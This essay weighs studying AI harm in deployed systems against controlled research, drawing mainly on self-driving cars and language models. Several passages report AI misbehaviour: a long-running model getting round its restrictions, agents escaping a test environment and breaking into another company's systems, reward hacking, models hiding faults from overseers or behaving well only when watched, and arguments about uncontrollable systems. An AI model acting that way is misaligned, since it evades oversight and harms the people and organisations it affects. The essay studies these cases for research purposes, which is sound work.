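# Does studying AI harm require access to deployed systems? The evidence from self-driving cars

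## What the dispute is about

Researchers who study how AI systems harm people disagree about where to do that research. Some want to study deployed systems, those in use by or among the public, because they think harm arises from how a system interacts with real people, places and habits. This work is mostly observational, meaning that the researcher follows ordinary use without setting its conditions. Others prefer controlled research, in which the researcher sets the conditions and varies one thing at a time, whether on a test track, in a simulator or in a randomised trial. They argue that only controlled research can show what caused a harm, and that some harms are so grave that they must be found before release.

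In practice the two positions overlap. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, bases its judgement that its cars are ready for the road on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It presents its published crash data as a check after the fact. The remaining, narrower dispute is over which questions about harm can't be answered until the public is using the system, and how much an outsider can find out without the company's help.

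Both sides cite self-driving cars, partly because they have been in public use for a while. Cars using Tesla's Autopilot system have been in fatal crashes since 2016, according to Bartneck (2022) in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in Phoenix in 2020. Harms on the road are also fairly easy to count, because it is usually clear whether someone died or an airbag opened. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, ordered companies to report crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with advanced driver assistance.

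Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and 42,795 people died in traffic. *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (Brookings, 2024) gives the rate as 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that the rate for unimpaired drivers is closer to one death per 200 million miles, which would make the standard more than two and a half times stricter. Officials with legal powers also investigate when a self-driving car kills someone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reported on the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. California's motor vehicle department withdrew the permit of Cruise, a robotaxi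 company, in October 2023 after a series of incidents, including one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

"Self-driving car" refers to two different kinds of machine, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. People usually distinguish them using a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the human does |
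|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task within set limits | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task within set limits and copes with its own failures | Nothing, within those limits |
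| 5 | Does the whole driving task wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

Below, "driver assistance" means Level 2, and "automated driving system" means Levels 3 to 5. The "set limits" are the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work, known as its operational design domain.

Most cars that people own and call self-driving have only driver assistance. Tesla's page for its most advanced consumer product, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". A robotaxi is a company-run car that carries paying passengers using an automated driving system. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, classes Waymo's system as Level 4, with no human driving from inside the car or remotely, though remote staff do help cars that get stuck. The labels are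 easy to misapply. Bartneck puts most autonomous vehicles of 2022 at Level 3, but he also quotes Tesla's demand for constant supervision, which is hard to reconcile with that level. In 2020 a Munich court ruled that the name "Autopilot" misled consumers.

The distinction between driver assistance and robotaxis matters here partly because of who supervises the car. A study of driver assistance is always a study of software and a person together, and the person may not be supervising. Bartneck describes drivers who hang small weights on the steering wheel so that the car's sensor detects hands that are not there. In a robotaxi, the passenger is not allowed to touch the controls, and the operator takes full responsibility for the driving.

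The other reason is ownership. The owner of a private car can lend or sell it to a tester. Tesla says the owner also decides whether video from the cabin camera leaves the car, although in 2021 the company began requiring drivers to agree to let it receive footage of crashes. Nobody outside Waymo can buy a Waymo car. A researcher can ride in one, but Waymo holds the car's recordings.

Driver assistance is by far the more common of the two. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving at the end of September 2026, up 67% in a year, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). The count includes outright purchases but not free trials, according to Gazzetta's *Το 75% των νέων αγοραστών Tesla στη Βόρεια Αμερική επιλέγει το FSD*. Carscoops reported that, by May 2026, cars using the system had driven more than 10 billion miles under supervision.

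Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, less than a thirtieth as far. Its service is growing quickly, though. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that it operated in 15 US cities at the end of October, after giving 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far. Tesla's own robotaxis in Austin had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor by the end of September, eight times their total three months before.

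### Four kinds of access

"Access to deployed systems" can mean several things, and a researcher may have one of them and lack the rest.

The simplest form of access is using the product. Anyone with a Tesla can see how it behaves; Jake Fisher, an engineer at the magazine Consumer Reports, got a Model Y to drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programme of independent testing that treats the car as a black box, requiring no knowledge of its inner workings. One of its two tests resembles a driving licence exam, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The other places the driving system in simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes. Riding in a Waymo doesn't give researchers the means to run its software in a simulator,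 and the paper demonstrates its method on an open-source system.

Another kind of access is to logs and to exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Waymo voluntarily publishes much of this data. Its downloadable files include miles by location and a table of crashes with their federal report numbers, so outsiders can match Waymo's crash records to the federal reports (Waymo, 2025). However, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that the company does not disclose exact fleet sizes, which leaves journalists to estimate them. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits to robotaxi services, publishes total rides and miles but redacts the number of trips in each census tract, so outsiders cannot tell which neighbourhoods Waymo drives in.

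Access to internals means access to the software, the trained models, the design documents and the company's test procedures. Robotaxi companies have described their testing in outline, but Liu and colleagues found that the detailed protocols were mostly not public. They also point out that the newest systems, in which a neural network handles everything from sensor input to steering, are hard to interpret. An inspector with full access to such a network might still not be able to tell why the car braked late.

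The remaining kind is failure records, which include crash reports, recalls, police files and investigators' findings. California also makes companies that test on its roads report every "disengagement", when the human driver had to take control. The quality of these records varies. Bartneck found California's data for 2014 to 2017 very incomplete, and companies at first filled in the forms by hand. Brookings noted in 2024 that the 2021 federal order did not require companies to report the miles they had driven. Operators also lack some information themselves. To learn whether a crash caused a serious injury, Waymo requests the police report under public records law, and it marks the case as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time.

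### Failure, hazard and harm

A failure occurs when the system does the wrong thing. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. A harm occurs when someone is hurt or loses something.

The Uber crash of March 2018 involved a failure, two hazards and a harm. The test car was driving itself near Phoenix, with a safety driver on board, when Elaine Herzberg pushed her bicycle across the road. The failure was that the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle whose path it could not predict. The hazards were that the car's automatic braking was off and that the safety driver was allegedly watching a television show on her phone. The harm was Herzberg's death. She was the first bystander killed by a self-driving car, and she had never chosen to use one, so "deployed" has to include systems that operate around the public, even if the public doesn't use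 them.

A failure need not hurt anyone. In California in 2021, a software fault shut down a car's driving system, and the car's momentum carried it into the median strip of a city street. If a person had been standing there, the same fault could have killed them. A hazard can also arise in a car with no fault, where testing each component would find nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot and risks a collision, and a car that brakes hard for good reason and risks being hit by the vehicle behind.

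Crash counts don't measure failures, and they measure harm only roughly. Waymo's counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported to the regulator, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The choice of what to count also affects the access a researcher needs. A serious injury usually leaves a police or hospital record outside the company, while a misreading of the road that hurt nobody may be recorded only in the car's logs.

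### External validity, confounding and exposure

External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which the researcher obtained it. A car that stops ten times out of ten for a dummy on a dry track in daylight may not stop for a child who runs out between parked vans at dusk. Controlled research is often criticised for limited external validity, but data from public roads have the same weakness. When Waymo published a favourable comparison of its cars with human drivers in 2023, Brookings objected that it applied only to the restricted areas and driving conditions in which the cars then operated.

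Confounding occurs when the groups being compared differ in some way, other than the one being studied, that could explain the result. If drivers switch assistance on for dry motorways and off in town, the assisted miles will have fewer crashes even if the software drives no better than they do. Waymo (2023) says a fair comparison has to account for road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. The effect can be large. On the kinds of streets where its cars drive most, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi that drove exactly like Phoenix's human drivers would therefore have less than a third of the injury crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco.

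A harm rate is the number of harms divided by some measure of exposure. Ten crashes in a year is a poor record for a fleet that drove one million miles but a good one for a fleet that drove a hundred million. Choosing which measure of exposure to use is difficult. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its rides fell by 3%, because the cars drove far more miles with nobody aboard. By the third quarter, 47.9% of all miles were empty. If the number of crashes had stayed the same, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 15% and the rate per ride would have risen by about 3%. Empty miles are irrelevant to the risk to passengers, but an empty car can hit a cyclist as easily as a full one can.

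## The arguments for studying harm in use and under control

Advocates of studying harm in use make one of two claims, though some shift between them. The strong claim is that access to deployed systems is necessary, because even the best tests will miss some harms. The weak claim is that access adds something, such as a more accurate rate of harm or a failure that testers happened to miss. If the strong claim holds for a harm, a regulator who waits for laboratory evidence of it will never get it. If only the weak claim holds, better tests could replace access, and the choice between them depends on cost and speed.

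### Textbook problems and real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to turn general worries about dangerous AI into problems researchers could work on. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, but the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by what went wrong in the design, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example.

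The designer may have specified the wrong objective. A cleaning robot might then knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it won't find any messes (reward hacking). The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be fine but the learning goes wrong, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration) or applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

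Researchers can study such problems without deploying anything. Amodei and colleagues call them "ready for experimentation today" and propose experiments for each. Even the experiment with the vase is demanding, because if the designer penalises the robot for every change to the room, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing things.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the five problems and looked for real cases that fitted them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

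- Premise 1: A list of safety problems is only useful if it describes how systems fail in practice.
- Premise 2: In real cases, the main causes were mostly missing from the list.
- Premise 3: Theory alone would not have supplied those causes.
- Conclusion: Researchers must validate safety problems inductively, building up their account of what goes wrong from real cases.

They chose two fatal crashes as examples of unsafe exploration, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla on Autopilot. Both companies had a safeguard that people failed to use. Uber's managers rarely checked on their safety drivers, and the Tesla driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it.

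Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a class action over privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that Amodei's framework assumes a well-meaning designer who overlooks something, whereas a powerful company may knowingly accept harm to other people.

For scalable oversight, they chose a cancer advice system built on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented IBM from using patient records, so the system drew on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Then US regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

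These cases give premise 2 limited support. Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of cases to fit the categories, and they call the paper an initial investigation. Because they looked only at failures, they can't say how often poor supervision causes harm compared with a badly specified objective.

Premise 3 is harder to defend. Raji and Dobbe themselves call overreliance on automation a well-studied phenomenon, and they cite research from 1997, almost two decades before the Tesla crash. A tester who knew that research could have looked for the problem before Autopilot went on sale. The Watson project also ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, so the hospital discovered the tool's faults without a public release.

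Raji and Dobbe argue that safeguarding a system properly requires validation against real cases. They made this argument without needing access to a running system, working instead from records of failure: accident investigators' reports, a lawsuit, a university's internal review and journalism. Their paper is good evidence that researchers need such records, but offers little evidence on whether they need a car's logs or software. It also leaves plenty for experimenters to do. For example, once a crash has shown that drivers stop paying attention, an experimenter can use a simulator to measure how quickly this happens.

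### What benchmarks and forecasts miss

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, makes a similar argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can test a model or forecast its effects before people use it, but Mollen argues that both methods leave gaps that research under real-world conditions has to fill.

Mollen uses "testing" to mean benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. He says they have four limits. People who write a benchmark may test only for the capabilities they already know about. Their results may lack external validity, because it is hard to imitate all the ways people will use a model. The benchmark may also lack construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. A benchmark for "fairness", for example, needs a clear account of what fairness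 is, and Mollen says some lack one. Finally, some harms occur outside the model, such as job losses, which researchers can't predict by scoring a chatbot's answers.

Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which researchers consult a panel of experts until they reach a consensus. Mollen doubts that experts can predict much about settings as complicated as a hospital or a labour market. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. Large language models make forecasting harder because they are too big for anyone to understand fully (OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 117 million for GPT-1 two years earlier) and may gain abilities that smaller versions lacked. Researchers dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly. Mollen replies that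 his argument requires only that nobody knows everything a model can do.

The first three of the four limits of benchmarks support only the weak claim, because they are matters of degree. A better benchmark would cover more capabilities, resemble ordinary use more closely and define its terms properly. The fourth limit supports the strong claim, because job losses depend on what employers do with a model as well as on the model itself. Mollen doesn't separate the two claims. In his abstract he describes real-world knowledge as something that laboratory work cannot provide, but later he calls it "impossible or difficult to obtain" in that way.

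He says real-world research can add evidence on how a model performs where people will use it, which of several models suits that setting, and how an organisation should fit the model into its work. It can also detect social effects as they emerge and show whether a system meets ethical requirements. Many of his examples are trials inside one institution, such as the British education department's test of whether ChatGPT could help officials summarise training plans. Such a trial requires a working model and willing staff, but no release to the public.

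Some of his examples are also controlled studies. In one, researchers tested phishing emails on 112 Harvard students. People wrote some of the emails, language models wrote others, and some were joint efforts. The researchers chose which students received which emails, and found that the human-written ones fooled far more students. A randomised trial with real users can therefore be both "real-world" and "controlled".

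Mollen also admits that finding a harm may not lead to a remedy. Engineers can redesign a toaster after a fire, but they can't fix a language model as simply. An organisation that pays to use another company's model can only change how it uses the model or stop using it.

### Who learns from cars on the road

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe assumes that deployment produces knowledge and asks who gets it. Car companies learn from public roads, where everyone shares the risk, but they keep most of what they learn to themselves. He calls this the "privatization of learning" and concludes that companies should have to share their data.

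His main example is Tesla. Elon Musk, its chief executive, described the cars as a network in which each car learns whatever any other learns and each owner acts as a trainer. According to Tesla, customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016. Yet Tesla's report to California for that year covered only four test cars and 550 miles, with a disengagement about every three miles. When Consumer Reports called for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla answered that it made decisions using real-world data, which the magazine could not see. After the fatal crash of 2016, federal investigators could establish from Tesla's data that the car hadn't detected the truck in its path, but not why.

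Stilgoe contrasts this with aviation, where regulators require flight recorders and investigators share what they find. He argues that outsiders can't learn why a system failed without the company's data. He is dismissive of companies' filmed demonstrations and says that public bumps and scrapes are more informative, but he doesn't claim that every useful study of cars has to take place on public roads.

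Three difficulties remain. First, shared data may not explain why a car acted as it did, because neural networks are so hard to interpret. Second, the deployed system keeps changing. NHTSA published its report on the 2016 crash eight months later, and by then Tesla had changed Autopilot markedly through wireless updates. An observational study may therefore describe software that has since been replaced, while a laboratory can keep testing an old version. Third, companies regard the data as commercially valuable, so industry representatives want to share it only where safety is at stake. Companies that volunteer data, as Waymo does, still choose what to leave out.

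Musk raised a more basic objection. He told a journalist to "do the bloody math," arguing that if Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes, anyone who discourages its use is killing people. On this view, the total number of deaths is the only thing worth learning. Stilgoe replies that people also care, reasonably, about who controls a risk and whether it is shared fairly, which can't be learned from the total.

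### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a policy of learning from use, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases systems in steps, watches what people do with them, and uses the results to make the next system safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says the company hoped to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios by deploying weaker systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.

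OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, states the main premise, OpenAI's expectation that AI will improve gradually. If it does, each system will resemble the next, and what people learn from one will help with the other. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company acknowledges that the lessons of today's systems would be much less useful if progress came in one large leap. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, even if progress is gradual.

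Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the 2025 post's account of GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first withheld in 2019 because it feared misuse. The post treats that decision as outsized caution, a product of the older view that AGI would arrive all at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment can include holding a model back until a small release has shown what it does.

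The best evidence for the policy comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work unsupervised for long periods, and the model got round restrictions in ways that no existing test had revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. It found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This partly answers Mollen's doubt about remedies, although only a developer can retrain a model. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

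The episode supports a weaker claim than that. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked on shorter tasks, and it now says that tests should be as long as real tasks. A longer test might have caught some of the same behaviour. The users were also OpenAI's own employees, so the episode shows the value of closely watched use but not of releasing a model to the public. The only account of the episode comes from OpenAI, and it supports OpenAI's own policy.

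Later in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He still defended iterative deployment in November, saying that the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe is to confront it with reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks at a New York Times event. That claim goes further than the 2025 post, which pairs learning from deployment with testing beforehand.

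The policy has always had an exception. In 2023 OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment outweighed the benefits. In 2025 it said it might test a dangerous model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

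OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company keeps models in sealed-off environments during research, tests and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. Altman had explained the underlying view on a podcast in October. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*, he said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, but he would not accept truly catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control. OpenAI therefore relies on learning from use where society can recover from the harm, but its position on harm society can't recover from is close to that of people who want controlled research first.

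### Cause and effect in ordinary use

Preventing a harm usually requires knowing what caused it, and supporters of controlled research point out that confounding makes this hard to establish in ordinary use. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares this to biology. So many factors affect an animal in the wild that it is hard to isolate cause and effect. Laboratory experiments give more reliable and repeatable results, but laboratory mice often behave differently from wild ones.

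Suppose heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may be making them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. A company could have a record of every conversation and still not know which. If researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot a lot or a little, a difference in loneliness afterwards would be good evidence that the amount of use caused it.

Observation can sometimes show causes. Researchers can measure the other differences between the groups and adjust for them, although they can't adjust for a difference they never thought to measure. They can also use accidents of timing, such as by comparing users who received an update with those who received it a month later. A crash investigator with a good recording can sometimes work out the cause of a single event without a comparison group. But observers usually lack a good way to rule out explanations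 they haven't considered.

Controlled research may also depend on access to deployed systems. Hiscott cites reports that the model Meta submitted to a benchmark was specially tuned and differed from the version it released. A tester who wants to know about the released version has to test that version. The company could also run the chatbot experiment above far more easily than an outsider, because it can change what each user sees. An outsider would have to recruit volunteers and trust them to follow instructions.

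Hiscott defends only the weak claim that benchmarks will miss some of what happens in society. She is more concerned about delay. Good evidence of harm arrives slowly by either method, and companies have an interest in the delay. She therefore argues that governments shouldn't wait for proof before requiring developers to document risky behaviour and monitor the effects of their models.

### Consent

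A company that releases an unproven system in order to learn from it is, in effect, doing research on people. Researchers normally need the consent of the people they study. Most people affected by such a release have not consented, and some, such as pedestrians, don't know the research is happening. Critics conclude that the company should have studied the system elsewhere.

Mollen groups the objections under four principles of research ethics. Non-maleficence means doing no harm, but in an open setting researchers may not know whom they have harmed and so be unable to compensate them. Beneficence means that research should do good, but private companies now do much of the research and choose questions that suit their business. Respect for autonomy requires informed consent and a way to withdraw, which are hard to offer when an employer or a government office is trying out the system. Distributive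 justice means sharing risks and benefits fairly, but researchers may prefer to run trials where there is little regulation and people have the least protection.

Carmakers used to do more of their experimenting in private. Stilgoe notes that they typically crash a new model more than twenty times in tests to satisfy regulators. By contrast, after a customer died using Autopilot, Tesla described the system as "in a public beta phase". A Cadillac spokesman said its rival system was late because the company would not "beta test" with customers.

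Mollen reports a defence of real-world trials by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who argues that a small, closely monitored trial does less damage than a full release because researchers notice problems early and can correct them. The argument is persuasive if the company would otherwise have released the system to everyone, but much less so if it could have kept testing in private.

It is also unclear what consent could mean on a public road, where nobody can ask every pedestrian. A strict consent rule would forbid learner drivers too. Societies usually deal with such risks through licences and laws. Mollen doesn't call for an end to real-world research either. He discusses the EU's AI Act, which sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world. Researchers must obtain informed consent, give vulnerable people extra protection, and register a plan that states the purpose and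 length of the trial.

The consent objection applies to the company that exposes people to a system. It is much weaker against an outsider who studies a system already in use, since counting crashes puts nobody in danger. Privacy is the exception, because people who talk to a chatbot haven't agreed to let strangers read their conversations. Once the public has borne the risk, Stilgoe's argument supports giving outsiders more access, because otherwise only the company gains from what happened.

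### Harms that cannot happen even once

Some people think that learning from use fails completely for the worst harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, put the argument in terms of a "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). In outline:

- Premise 1: People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors.
- Premise 2: Above some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
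- Premise 3: A method that keeps weaker systems safe may fail above that level.
- Conclusion: The first system above that level has to be safe, and its developers will have had no chance to learn from a failure at that level.

If the premises are true, nobody can study this harm in deployed systems, because it could be observed only once. Car crashes are terrible, but people can learn from them afterwards. The family of the driver who died in the 2016 Tesla crash said that his accident had led to improvements that made the technology safer.

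John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, reached a related conclusion in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth reasons that if this works for AI, humanity will probably be all right. Safety researchers should therefore concentrate on situations where it doesn't work, such as a sudden jump in ability or a system that deceives its overseers. The cycle can also break down because nobody notices the problem. When developers train a model on human approval, they may teach it to hide its faults from the people who judge it. Releasing more versions wouldn't help if the failures looked like successes, because the company wouldn't learn from them.

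OpenAI challenges premise 3 by proposing to approach the dangerous level in small steps, so that there is less to discover at the end. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, offered a more careful version in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that there will be a first critical try, but argued that researchers can learn something about safety from earlier experiments and failures. Mollen would reject the argument earlier, at premise 2. He suggests that forecasters give too much attention to gripping but unlikely scenarios, and he counts superintelligence among them.

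The main disagreement is over how closely systems below the dangerous level resemble those above it, and nobody can measure that in advance. The same uncertainty limits controlled research. A laboratory test is safe because the system can't do much damage, but that also makes it different from the case that worries Yudkowsky. His argument is a good reason not to wait for the harm to occur, but a much weaker reason to expect that laboratory tests will reveal it.

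### Failures made on purpose

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues proposed that researchers deliberately create misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and study them in the laboratory. Researchers could then get evidence without waiting for misalignment to arise on its own. Biologists study diseases in a similar way, using fruit flies and mice bred to have a particular condition.

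Researchers first choose a failure they fear, such as a model behaving well only when its input suggests that someone is watching. They train a model to have that fault and confirm that it does. Then they vary the training to find out what makes the fault appear or disappear, and try out possible fixes. Because they put the fault there themselves, they can tell whether a fix has removed it or merely hidden it. Someone who observes a deployed model rarely has that advantage, and may be unable to tell whether a model that seems honest really is.

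On this argument, the strong claim is false for this type of harm, because researchers can produce the failure and learn about its causes without any public use. The argument is compatible with the weak claim. A fault that researchers train into a model on purpose may differ from one that arises by itself, just as a mouse bred to have a disease may not respond to a drug as a human patient would. The less the researchers had to force the result, the more they can learn from it about ordinary training. Even a very natural example shows only that a failure can happen, so someone still has to count failures and exposure in use to find out how often it does.

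Creating dangerous behaviour carries its own risk, which researchers can reduce by using weaker models and isolating them. OpenAI similarly says in its 2025 post that when it can't observe a behaviour in the world, it looks for ways to observe it safely by testing models with restricted abilities in secure environments.

Developers can also start from a failure in use and recreate it under control. In 2026, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with the new monitor switched on, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. But the model didn't always attempt the same actions again, partly because its behaviour is somewhat random and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the original conditions exactly.

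## Controlled tests of cars and of the people supervising them

Car researchers also create dangerous situations on purpose, largely because real ones are rare. Liu and colleagues, mainly at the University of Michigan, note that a car would need to drive billions of miles to meet enough of them for a meaningful evaluation. Researchers therefore stage dangerous situations on a track, make them more frequent in a simulator, replay old crashes with software in place of the human driver, or try to fool the car's cameras. When they study driver assistance, they also have to test the person supervising the car.

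### A driving test for software

Liu and colleagues' version of the driving licence exam covers 14 basic skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. It tests ordinary driving as well as emergencies. The researchers cite an analysis in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test made up only of unusual events would miss most crashes. To check the exam's coverage, they compared their list with crash records from Washtenaw County, Michigan, where the collision types it covers made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in 2021.

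Testers turn each skill into a scenario with a few adjustable numbers. When another car cuts in, those numbers are the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 cut-ins from a dataset of recorded traffic to see which combinations occur in practice. They graded each combination by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, using human drivers' braking as the scale. A high-risk case requires harder braking than people used in about 99% of the recorded cut-ins. They left out cases that needed almost no response and cases that needed a stronger response than any human driver had managed.

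They ran each case three times, because driving software may respond differently to the same situation. A collision in any run meant failing the case, and failing one case was enough to fail the skill.

Nobody can test every combination of gap and speed, so the researchers assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They count a narrower range of cases as similar when the test is harder. In the cut-in scenario, they set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The 95% confidence they attach to a pass depends on this assumption, which would be wrong for software that can handle gaps of 10 and 12 metres but not 11.

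They tried the exam on Autoware, an open-source driving system designed for Level 4, in a simulated copy of the university's test track, Mcity. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills and failed these eight:

| Situation | Cases | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
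| Another vehicle enters a roundabout the car is in | 74 | 46% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car enters a busy roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 3% |
| Car turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

Pass and fail are crude measures, since a car that crashes 3% of the time gets the same mark as one that crashes 79% of the time. Autoware also passed some skills by driving too cautiously. It overreacted in 81% of the cut-in cases, and it often waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left the crosswalk. Such caution can cause rear-end collisions. Liu and colleagues graded safety margins separately, so their test can detect bad driving that hasn't yet caused a crash.

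They then tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on the track. Robotic platforms, low enough for a car to drive over, carried a dummy car and a dummy child. They attached only a positioning device to the Tesla and took no data from its own systems. The Tesla passed all ten cases. In five, the dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other five, the dummy child crossed away from a crosswalk. These were two of the situations Autoware had handled worst in simulation.

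Ten passes are weak evidence that the Tesla is safe. A car with a 25% chance of failing each case would still pass ten in a row about once in 18 attempts. The tests also took place at about 20 mph, and Liu and colleagues present them only as a demonstration that the method works on a commercial car. The tests do show that outsiders can examine a driver assistance product without the company's help. The results came out in October 2026 but cover version 12.5.5, which dates from 2024, so track tests can go out of date, as observational studies can.

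The staged driver is also simpler than a real one. In the cut-in scenario, the other car moves across into the tested car's lane at a constant speed whatever the tested car does, whereas a real driver might notice the problem and pull back.

### Making rare crashes common

A car's test results don't show how often it would crash in traffic, because that depends on how often each situation arises and whether the car's own driving leads to dangerous situations. To estimate a crash rate, researchers have to simulate continuous driving among other vehicles, but almost all of that driving is uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made dangerous events much more frequent and then corrected for the increase, a technique statisticians call importance sampling.

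Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in one out of 50 of those cut-ins. Its true crash rate is one in 500,000 encounters, so a tester would need millions of ordinary encounters to measure it. The tester instead makes the simulated driver cut in during half of the encounters, so 1,000 encounters produce about 500 cut-ins and ten crashes. Each crash is then weighted by the probability of a cut-in in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The ten weighted crashes add up to 0.002 crashes per 1,000 encounters, which equals the true rate of one in 500,000.

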